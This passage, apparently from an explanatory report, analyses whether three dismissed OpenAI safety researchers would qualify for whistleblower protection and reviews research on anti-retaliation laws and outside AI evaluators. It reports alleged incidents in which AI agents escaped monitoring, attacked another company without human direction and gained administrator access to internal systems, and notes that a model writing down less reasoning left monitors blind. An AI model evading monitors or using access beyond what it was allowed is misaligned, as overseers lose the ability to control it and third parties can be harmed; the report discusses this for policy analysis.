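SB 53 protects only employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents. Korbak has a good argument that he was one, because OpenAI made him its technical contact for an investigation into agents that had escaped its control. Balesni also worked on that investigation, which helps his case. OpenAI could reply that helping to investigate one attack did not make either man responsible for preventing future attacks.

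Wang is harder to classify. She worked on AI safety, but her best-known work concerned the speed of the whole industry. A judge would want to know her job description and daily work. She might not qualify if she mainly studied policies for slowing down AI, but she probably would if she also reviewed tests for dangerous behaviour.

All this assumes the three worked in California. If one of them had a British contract, UK law would apply instead, and it does not require a worker's job to include responsibility for safety incidents.

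### Did they warn of a catastrophic danger?

Each researcher must also have had good grounds to believe that OpenAI was creating a specific catastrophic danger or breaking SB 53.

Wang's concern that AI is moving too fast is probably too general to be protected. Balesni publicly wrote that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. That is a catastrophic risk, but he didn't say there what OpenAI was doing to cause it. He also proposed that companies not adopt certain designs in future, which OpenAI could call a policy suggestion rather than a warning about its current activities. His case would be stronger if he had told the executive that Astra already used such a design and that monitors were missing dangerous behaviour as a result.

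Korbak may come closest to meeting SB 53's threshold. He says he spent months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning, and the agents had just shown that they could attack another company without human direction. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks by a model without meaningful human oversight, even if the company is still developing the model. However, he must also have had good grounds to think that such an attack could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It might not be enough if he wrote in an email only that "monitoring is getting worse," but his case would be much stronger if he wrote that the monitors could miss another escape and that the agents might then disable a hospital network.

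Some of California's allegations make that fear seem more reasonable. The state says OpenAI's agents got into foreign government databases containing health information and obtained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. According to the complaint, the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. But these incidents help Korbak only to the extent that he knew about them when he gave his warnings.

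The researchers could avoid the question of scale if they had reported a breach of SB 53, for example by telling a manager that OpenAI was testing agents without the monitoring its published safety framework required. No public account of their objections includes such a report.

Two OpenAI employees gave a more specific warning months before the attack, according to the House Democrats, who cite The New York Times. They told executives that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time. This warning concerned something the company was already doing, so it fits SB 53 better than a proposal about future designs does.

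### Is METR a protected recipient?

Balesni's conversations with the senior executive and the board member probably count as reports to people with authority over him, if what he told them meets the danger threshold. The case for protecting his Slack post is weaker. Pachocki was in the channel, but linking to an outsider's proposal may not count as disclosing information about OpenAI.

Neither METR nor Redwood Research is on SB 53's list of recipients. Both are private organisations with no authority over OpenAI's staff. Korbak might argue that METR was acting on OpenAI's behalf and should count as part of the company's own investigation. That would be an ambitious reading, because the law requires an internal recipient to have authority over the employee or to be another covered employee.

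Korbak's statement that talking to METR was his job may therefore hurt his claim to be a whistleblower but help his defence against the accusation of misconduct. If OpenAI had approved the conversations, they were ordinary work, and he did not need whistleblower protection to have them. OpenAI would then have to explain what in those conversations broke its rules.

Whether each man would be protected depends mainly on the wording of any authorisation OpenAI gave him. Balesni says he had permission to discuss the proposal with Greenblatt. That permission may have covered only a particular version of the text, or required him to use OpenAI's own messaging system. If OpenAI simply told him he could talk to Greenblatt, its complaint about Signal would be less convincing.

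The letter of 8 October came after the dismissals, so it can't have caused them, and neither can any later report to the Attorney General.

### What would section 1102.5 add?

Section 1102.5 protects reports of a suspected violation of any law, not just SB 53, and it covers all three researchers because they were employees, whatever their jobs were. It could protect Korbak if he told his superiors that restricting METR would make OpenAI's public account of the attack misleading, but it probably wouldn't protect him if he complained only that METR deserved more access.

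California's lawsuit could help him show that such a belief was reasonable. The state alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested its models under strict control, even though it had missed signs that agents were escaping. An employee who made the same point internally before the state did would have been reporting possible deception. He could keep his protection even if California later lost the case.

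The section also protects an employee whose employer fears he will talk to the authorities. The Attorney General opened his investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI later that month, around the time its security team was inspecting the phones. If internal messages showed that executives worried about what Korbak might tell the state's investigators, he could have a claim even if he had never contacted them. There is no public evidence of such messages.

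Wang might also have an argument under sections 1101 and 1102 of the Labor Code, which restrict employers' control over employees' political activities, because she had signed a petition asking the US government to pace AI development. But she would need evidence that OpenAI fired her for signing it, and her argument would be weak if many other OpenAI employees had signed it and kept their jobs.

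### Why did OpenAI fire them?

If any of their reports qualifies for protection, the researcher who made it must show that it contributed to the dismissal. Balesni wrote his proposal by August, so he could probably use California's 90-day presumption for any protected warning he gave with it. But the leak investigation is an obvious explanation for the timing, because OpenAI would have looked into the article in The Information even if no one had objected to its model designs.

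OpenAI's firing of all three on one day is consistent with both accounts. It may have finished one investigation and acted on the results, or used the investigation to remove three persistent critics together. Korbak had earlier written publicly that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does", and that he was happy to be allowed to say so. Because OpenAI had tolerated such blunt criticism, it is less likely to have fired him merely for criticizing it in public, but its executives may have been more sensitive about METR.

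OpenAI would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired each of them anyway. The best evidence might be how it treated the other employees whom security questioned. If two of them had also used disappearing messages with outsiders, but had never objected to anything and received only a warning, OpenAI would find it hard to explain why it fired Korbak. It would have a much better defence if it had fired people for similar breaches in the past.

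Because the messages disappeared, OpenAI may be unable to prove that they contained secrets, and the researchers may be unable to prove that they didn't. At this stage of the case, the burden of proof is on OpenAI. But a judge or jury might be suspicious of an employee who deleted messages, especially if company policy required him to keep them.

Wang's case depends on a different gap in the evidence. She says OpenAI gave her access to the executive's email as its reason for firing her, but OpenAI said it had no problem with that access. She could argue that OpenAI changed its explanation, which is often good evidence of pretext. OpenAI could answer that it objected to what she did with the email, although she says she didn't share its contents with anyone. The computer logs and her report of the mistake would be better evidence than either side's public statements.

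### What would the federal bill change?

S.1792, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would help most with the first two steps. Wang would not have to show that she was responsible for safety incidents. The three would need to have reasonably believed that OpenAI was failing to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger, but not that the danger could cause 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Korbak's warnings about monitoring would fit that standard better than Wang's concern about the speed of the industry.

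But the bill wouldn't protect disclosures to METR either, so a researcher fired only for what he told METR would still have no whistleblower claim, no matter how dangerous the model was. New employment laws also don't normally apply to earlier dismissals, so the bill probably wouldn't help these three even if Congress passed it.

### Company secrets and outside evaluators

OpenAI has secrets to protect. A new model design may have taken years of work, much of which a competitor could skip by learning how the design works. A leak could also make AI more dangerous. If the technique in The Information's report does make models more powerful and harder to monitor, other companies might copy it, which is the race Pachocki said he was worried about. An employer in that position can reasonably want a record of what its staff tell outsiders, and disappearing messages prevent it from keeping one.

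But evaluators depend on staff to tell them where to look. Suppose Ruth's company asks her to help an evaluator find out why its monitors missed an attack. She knows the new model writes down less of its reasoning, and the company considers why it does so a secret. She may lose her job if she explains this, but without her explanation the evaluator may blame the monitoring software and recommend a fix that won't work.

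Greenblatt's several roles made the boundary even harder to see. He was chief scientist at Redwood, worked as a contractor for METR and had written a proposal that Balesni supported. An OpenAI employee might have been allowed to discuss the attack logs with him as a METR contractor, but not new model designs with him as a campaigner. A conversation about why the monitors had failed could easily cover both.

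A company could make this easier by listing its secrets, providing an approved way to send messages and naming someone to answer questions about unclear cases within a day. If it saved the messages, it could check them for leaks, and an honest employee could use them to prove that she hadn't leaked anything. But she would probably be less frank about her managers if they could read what she wrote.

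### Anthropic's terms for METR and OpenAI's pilot

In October 2026, Anthropic agreed to give METR staff "employee-like access", including office space, hardware and internal systems. According to the Wall Street Journal investigation, the company told its employees that they should share information with METR, except in certain categories. An employee who is unsure whether she may answer a question can therefore assume that she may, unless an exception applies. This is close to the clear rules the three researchers had requested from OpenAI.

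One of the exceptions is "model architectures", which Anthropic said carried a high risk of leaking. Balesni was most worried about architectures. Under terms like these, he could probably have shared his general proposal with METR, but not the details of a specific design that made a model harder to monitor. He would have known what he couldn't share, but METR might have missed the danger he wanted it to find.

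Altman promised on 12 September to follow Anthropic in embedding evaluators with employee-level access. On 16 November, OpenAI announced its first agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering source code, training data and discussions with its engineers, depending on what each assessment needs. OpenAI may therefore let some evaluators see technical details that Anthropic withholds.

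The limits on talking to staff are stricter. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo can speak freely only to employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. The evaluators also can't read OpenAI's internal Slack. OpenAI answered that the evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

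According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that someone switched off the monitors for a weekend, but the logs no longer exist. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it can't publish the engineer's account. The rule prevents Apollo from publishing unfounded rumours, but it also gives OpenAI considerable control over whether Apollo can publish a true account that only OpenAI's staff can give.

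The engagements are short and narrow. Apollo has four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project. METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, although it had proposed a broader survey. All three dismissed researchers said the terms fell short of Altman's promise. Balesni said he heard auditors negotiating over small improvements in access during his last week at OpenAI, and asked colleagues why they were having those conversations after such a promise.

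OpenAI describes this as a first phase, so the terms may improve. It wrote protocols for employee discussions and for resolving disputes with these assessors, but does not appear to have published rules for staff who want to talk to other safety organisations. An employee who is not on Apollo's approved list also can't raise a concern about the company with Apollo confidentially, and would be safer contacting the Attorney General.

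### Are OpenAI's staff now afraid to speak?

Korbak says former colleagues have told the three dismissed researchers that they are afraid to talk to outsiders and to raise safety concerns. Wang says people inside OpenAI are hearing vague rumours meant to discredit the three. These reports are second-hand and come from people in a dispute with the company. Nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff. In early October, thezvi noted that current employees had not commented publicly on the firings, but they may have been afraid, or may not have known enough to judge.

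Even if OpenAI had good reasons for the dismissals, an employee who hears that a colleague lost his job over conversations with METR, but not which rule he broke, is likely to be more careful about talking to METR. In their letter, the three researchers particularly objected to the "very public manner" in which OpenAI had communicated about the firings. OpenAI could reassure staff without disclosing anything personal by explaining which outside conversations it permits, on which apps, and what employees should do if they think they have said too much.

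## Do anti-retaliation protections work?

There is good evidence that employees report problems more often when losing their job would harm them less. There is much less evidence that whistleblower laws stop employers from retaliating. Few employees win when the US Department of Labor decides their retaliation complaints. Almost all the research concerns fraud or workplace hazards, where an investigator can usually find out whether a report was true. Nobody appears to have measured the effects of whistleblower laws inside AI companies.

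### Do whistleblowers uncover 40% of fraud?

The figures that Ganz and Koch cite, 40% for whistleblowing and 16.5% for internal audits, come from a law review article that attributed nearly 40% to tips from employees. The numbers match a survey in the *2016 Report to the Nations* by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators. According to Meaden & Moore's *ACFE Report*, tips exposed 39.1% of frauds in that survey, but these included tips from customers, suppliers and other outsiders.

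In ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2024* (2024), tips exposed 43% of frauds, and 52% of those tips came from employees, so employee tips exposed about 22% of frauds. The 2026 edition also gives 43% for tips, according to Folsom Local News' *84% of fraudsters show at least one behavioral red flag* (2026). Porte Brown's *New Report Sheds Light on Recent Fraud Trends* puts the employees' share of those tips at 55%, so employee tips exposed about 24% of frauds, still a much larger share than internal audits exposed.

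But these surveys cover "occupational fraud", in which people cheat the organisation they work for, for example by submitting false invoices. The company usually wants to hear about this, and a tip can be a call to its own hotline from someone who never needs legal protection. Ruth, the invented safety tester, is in a different position because she is warning about something her managers have decided to do. The surveys also don't show how many tips would have arrived without whistleblower laws.

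Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied frauds by companies, which are closer to Ruth's case. They examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004, reading about 800 news articles on each to find out who first exposed it. Employees exposed 17% of the 152 frauds that were brought to light by someone other than the company's management or board. That was more than any other group, including auditors (about 10%) and the SEC (7%). The true figure for employees may be higher, because insiders may have secretly tipped off some of the journalists and investors who got the credit.

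### Do protections lead more people to report?

The best evidence comes from a study of unemployment benefits. When a state raises benefits, a dismissed worker loses less income, even though whistleblower law stays the same. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) found that after large increases, workers sent the regulator more complaints about workplace hazards. Violations and penalties rose too, so the extra complaints can't have been mostly false. The effect was concentrated in companies with poor employee relations and weak internal controls, where retaliation is more likely.

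An earlier version of the study, *The effects of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, estimated that a law that completely prevented whistleblowers from losing their jobs would increase complaints by 36.9%. No existing law is that effective, so the real gain is probably smaller. Highly paid staff may also respond differently. A higher unemployment benefit would make little difference to Elena, the invented engineer who earns $557,000 a year, and she would still lose her unvested equity.

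Evidence on actual whistleblower laws is less encouraging. Dyck and colleagues found that the share of exposed frauds that employees brought to light fell from 18% to 13% after Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. They suggest that protecting someone's current job is a small benefit compared with the ostracism whistleblowers face, and no benefit if the fraud bankrupts the company. However, the auditors' share meanwhile rose from 6% to 24%, so employees could have exposed as many frauds as before and still had a smaller share. The data also end in 2004, only two years after the act. The study found no sign that the law worked, but it is weak evidence that the law failed.

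Financial rewards seem to have a clearer effect. Under the False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the federal government can sue on its behalf and keep 15% to 30% of what it recovers. The government pays for much of American healthcare, so employees in that industry are more likely to qualify. In the same study, employees exposed 41% of frauds in healthcare, compared with 14% in other industries.

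Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, tested this more directly with over 5,000 lawsuits under the act. At different times, federal appeals courts had made rulings that increased whistleblowers' potential rewards only in the states each court covered. Whistleblowers then filed 6.9% more lawsuits in those states than otherwise expected.

Fear of retaliation is only one reason employees stay silent. Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, write that employees often don't know about regulators' whistleblowing programmes or doubt that regulators will investigate. Ganz and Koch say the primary deterrent is the belief that nobody will act. Even a perfect ban on retaliation would do little to encourage an employee to report if she thinks the official reading her report won't understand it.

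### Do protections prevent retaliation?

Most whistleblowers in the available studies say they suffered retaliation.

| Study | Whistleblowers | Share who suffered retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| Dyck and colleagues | 17 named employees who exposed frauds at large US companies | 82% lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed |
| Beri and Baker (2026) | 30 people from public lists of notable whistleblowers | 57% to 67% |
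| Dey and colleagues | Employees who sued under the False Claims Act between 1994 and 2012 | 79% |

The second row comes from *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, which gives a range because the facts of some cases are unknown. In the third study, dismissal was the most common form of retaliation, occurring in more than a third of cases, followed by harassment in about 16%. The employees said their companies had opened an internal investigation in only 6% of cases.

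These rates are probably too high for whistleblowers in general. Suppose a nurse tells her manager that the hospital is billing for tests it never did, and the manager corrects the bills and thanks her. She has no reason to sue and won't appear on a list of notable whistleblowers. The figures also rely largely on whistleblowers' own accounts, often from lawsuits against their employers.

The False Claims Act has banned retaliation since 1986, yet most people who sued under it said they suffered retaliation anyway. The rate might have been even higher without the ban. To find out, researchers would need to compare similar employees with and without protection, and none of these three studies does. A law review article, *A Public Calling for Private Employees*, argues that whistleblowers fare better in the few areas where protection is strong.

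The penalties may be too small to deter a large company. Elena might win about $1.1 million under the federal bill, but a company with revenue of $5 billion a year takes in that much every two hours. Ganz and Koch therefore propose fines set as a proportion of revenue, and criminal penalties for individual managers who retaliate. The risk of prison would probably deter a manager more than the risk that their employer would have to pay.

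### What happens to retaliation complaints?

Richard Moberly, a law professor, examined more than 700 Department of Labor decisions from the first three years of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Employees won 3.6% of the decisions after an initial investigation and 6.5% of those on appeal. Many lost before anyone considered why the company had fired them, because officials took a narrow view of whom and what the law covered. The contributing-factor test can't help an employee whose case ends at that stage. SB 53's narrow definition of a covered employee could cause the same problem in California.

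Moberly's win rates leave out settlements. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that about a fifth of whistleblower complaints to the department ended favourably for the worker, nearly all through settlements. A settlement might be worth two weeks' pay or two years', so that figure doesn't show how many people recovered what they had lost. A low success rate also doesn't show whether most complaints were weak or the department was too strict.

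Even a strong complaint can take years to resolve. The aviation law AIR21 gives investigators 60 days, but according to Wilson and colleagues, they took nearly four years to investigate a complaint from John Barnett, who had raised safety concerns at Boeing. Another three years passed before he was deposed. He died by suicide in March 2024, while the deposition was still under way.

Rewards can compensate people whom employment law does not. Dey and colleagues traced up to 1,168 whistleblowers through public records and compared them with coworkers of the same sex and similar age in similar jobs. The whistleblowers' income was still 7.3% to 8.6% lower, or $5,500 to $6,500 a year, ten years later. Their expected reward of about $140,000 would more than cover that loss.

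This is the largest study of what happens to whistleblowers, and its findings are more reassuring than the accounts of famous cases. But it measured income by the median income of each person's neighbourhood, so a whistleblower who took a 30% pay cut and stayed in the same house would seem to have lost nothing. The reward would also mean much less to an AI engineer. It equals about three years' salary for a typical employee but only three months' pay for Elena.

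### Can the law stop blacklisting?

Even when a company obeys a court order to pay a whistleblower, its competitors can decide not to hire her. Some states forbid employers from punishing an employee for whistleblowing in an earlier job. But an applicant who never gets a reply can't tell whether the company objected to her history or preferred someone else, and her lawyer has no dismissal letter to examine.

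The evidence on how often whistleblowing harms careers is mixed. Dyck and colleagues report that the lawyer of James Bingham, who exposed fraud at Xerox, said Bingham would "never get a job in Corporate America again". Beri and Baker found that whistleblowing harmed the careers of 43% to 57% of the people in their sample. By contrast, Dey and colleagues found the online career profiles of 89 whistleblowers and judged that 52% had moved to a job at least as good as the old one, 10% had moved to a worse one, and 21% had become self-employed. People whose careers never recovered may be less likely to keep a profile up to date, so outcomes for whistleblowers as a whole are probably somewhat worse than in this sample.

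More than a third of those 89 people changed industry. An accountant can do that and still use her training, but Ruth's skill is testing the most advanced AI models, and only a handful of companies build them. She could work for an outside evaluator, though probably for less money, and an evaluator that depends on her old employer for access might hesitate to hire her. The law can't do much about this except make her old employer compensate her. A court award or settlement could cover several years of lower earnings as well as the months she was out of work.

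### Do protections encourage false alarms?

An employee who expects to be fired for poor work has a reason to report a danger before that happens. Suppose Colin, a tester who keeps missing deadlines, hears that his manager plans to dismiss him. He sends Compliance an alarming email about a minor weakness in a model. If the company fires him the next week, it may have to defend a retaliation lawsuit, and some managers might keep him just to avoid one.

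Studies of rewards give little support to this worry. Dyck and colleagues found that shareholder lawsuits were less likely to be dismissed or settled for less than $3 million in healthcare, where employees had the strongest financial incentives to report. In the study of False Claims Act lawsuits, larger potential rewards led the government to spend 36.5% longer investigating the average case, and the share of cases that settled rose slightly. If the extra lawsuits had been mostly worthless, the government would probably have dropped them sooner.

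However, a reward goes only to someone whose case succeeds, so Colin would gain nothing from a bad one. A ban on retaliation can protect people who turn out to be wrong, so it gives him more to gain from a bad case. Economists have tested this in a laboratory game in which some players could report others for misconduct. When players could easily get protection by claiming to believe their reports, they made more true reports and more false ones. The players acting as prosecutors then investigated less, because they trusted the reports less. Stricter conditions for protection reduced the problem.

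The game gives good reason to worry about very loose standards, but the reasonable-belief standard is stricter than that. Colin would need evidence that would worry a competent tester, and his missed deadlines would still count against him if the company had recorded them before his email. In the unemployment-benefit study, which is closer to real life than a game, the extra complaints went along with more violations.

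Self-interest is a poor guide to whether a report is true. Among the cases with a named employee, Dyck and colleagues thought the whistleblower might have wanted to avoid liability for the fraud in 35%, and 29% involved a claim of wrongful dismissal. All of these cases had passed the researchers' filters for frivolous lawsuits. Beri and Baker judged that at least 87% of the whistleblowers they studied had some moral motive, although people prefer to describe their motives as moral.

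The evidence suggests fairly consistently that outside protections and rewards don't tempt staff to skip internal channels, which is another worry companies have. About three-quarters of SEC award recipients first tried to raise the matter inside their organisation, and larger rewards under the False Claims Act did not reduce the share of whistleblowers who did so. Half of the whistleblowers studied by Beri and Baker first reported to someone outside, but more than 80% had done so by their last report, which suggests that people often go outside because reporting inside didn't work.

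### What do AI staff know and fear?

Wilson and colleagues describe an anonymous survey which found that AI company employees either didn't know how to report concerns or feared retaliation for doing so. Like AIWI's interviews with insiders, the survey has no published sample size, and it is unclear how the organisers recruited respondents, so it can't show how common these fears are.

The individual answers are still useful. One employee knew of no government channel for whistleblowers and believed using one would breach a confidentiality agreement. That belief may well have been wrong. Another thought an anonymous disclosure to journalists might work best for an urgent and serious concern, but would have preferred a more direct and structured channel. This person might have given up legal protection without knowing a safer route existed. SB 53's notices to staff, which began after the survey,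 could correct some of these mistakes with little effort.

By early December 2026, neither California's Attorney General nor the EU's AI Office appeared to have published how many AI staff had used the new reporting channels. California's first summary is due in 2027.

A large number of internal reports would not necessarily be a bad sign. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied more than a million internal reports from US companies, using data from NAVEX, the reporting service that Anthropic also uses. Companies whose staff made more reports later faced fewer lawsuits and paid smaller settlements. The reports themselves may not have prevented the lawsuits, since well-run companies may both attract more reports and break fewer laws. But a year without any safety reports would be weak evidence that an AI company was doing well.

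### How much does fraud tell us about AI?

The research applies best to reports that someone can check. If a tester says her company skipped a test that its safety framework required, an investigator can ask for the test records, much as he would ask for invoices in a fraud case. If she says a model helped her plan a biological weapon in an experiment, he can repeat the experiment. Testers have no obvious reason to fear losing their jobs less than nurses or accountants do, so protection should encourage these reports too, though perhaps not by the same amount.

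It applies much less well to forecasts. Suppose fifty testers each correctly warn that a different model has a 2% chance of causing a disaster. On average, one disaster will follow, and the other 49 warnings will look like false alarms. A regulator that judged whistleblowers by what happened afterwards would wrongly conclude that almost all of the warnings were unfounded.

Like Ruth and her managers, experts disagree about these odds far more than they disagree about whether an invoice is false. In the workplace-safety study, the researchers knew the extra complaints had merit because a regulator could look for violations of existing rules. If Ruth reports a lawful release, there may be no violation to find. Ganz and Koch want agencies that receive AI reports to have technical experts to evaluate them, but an expert could only judge whether Ruth's reasoning was sound, not whether the attack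 would happen.

Ruth's case also differs in timing, because she has only two weeks before the release. Among the cases in Beri and Baker where the wrongdoing was continuing and its end date was known, it typically lasted about three years, so a report made a year after it began could still stop two years of fraud.
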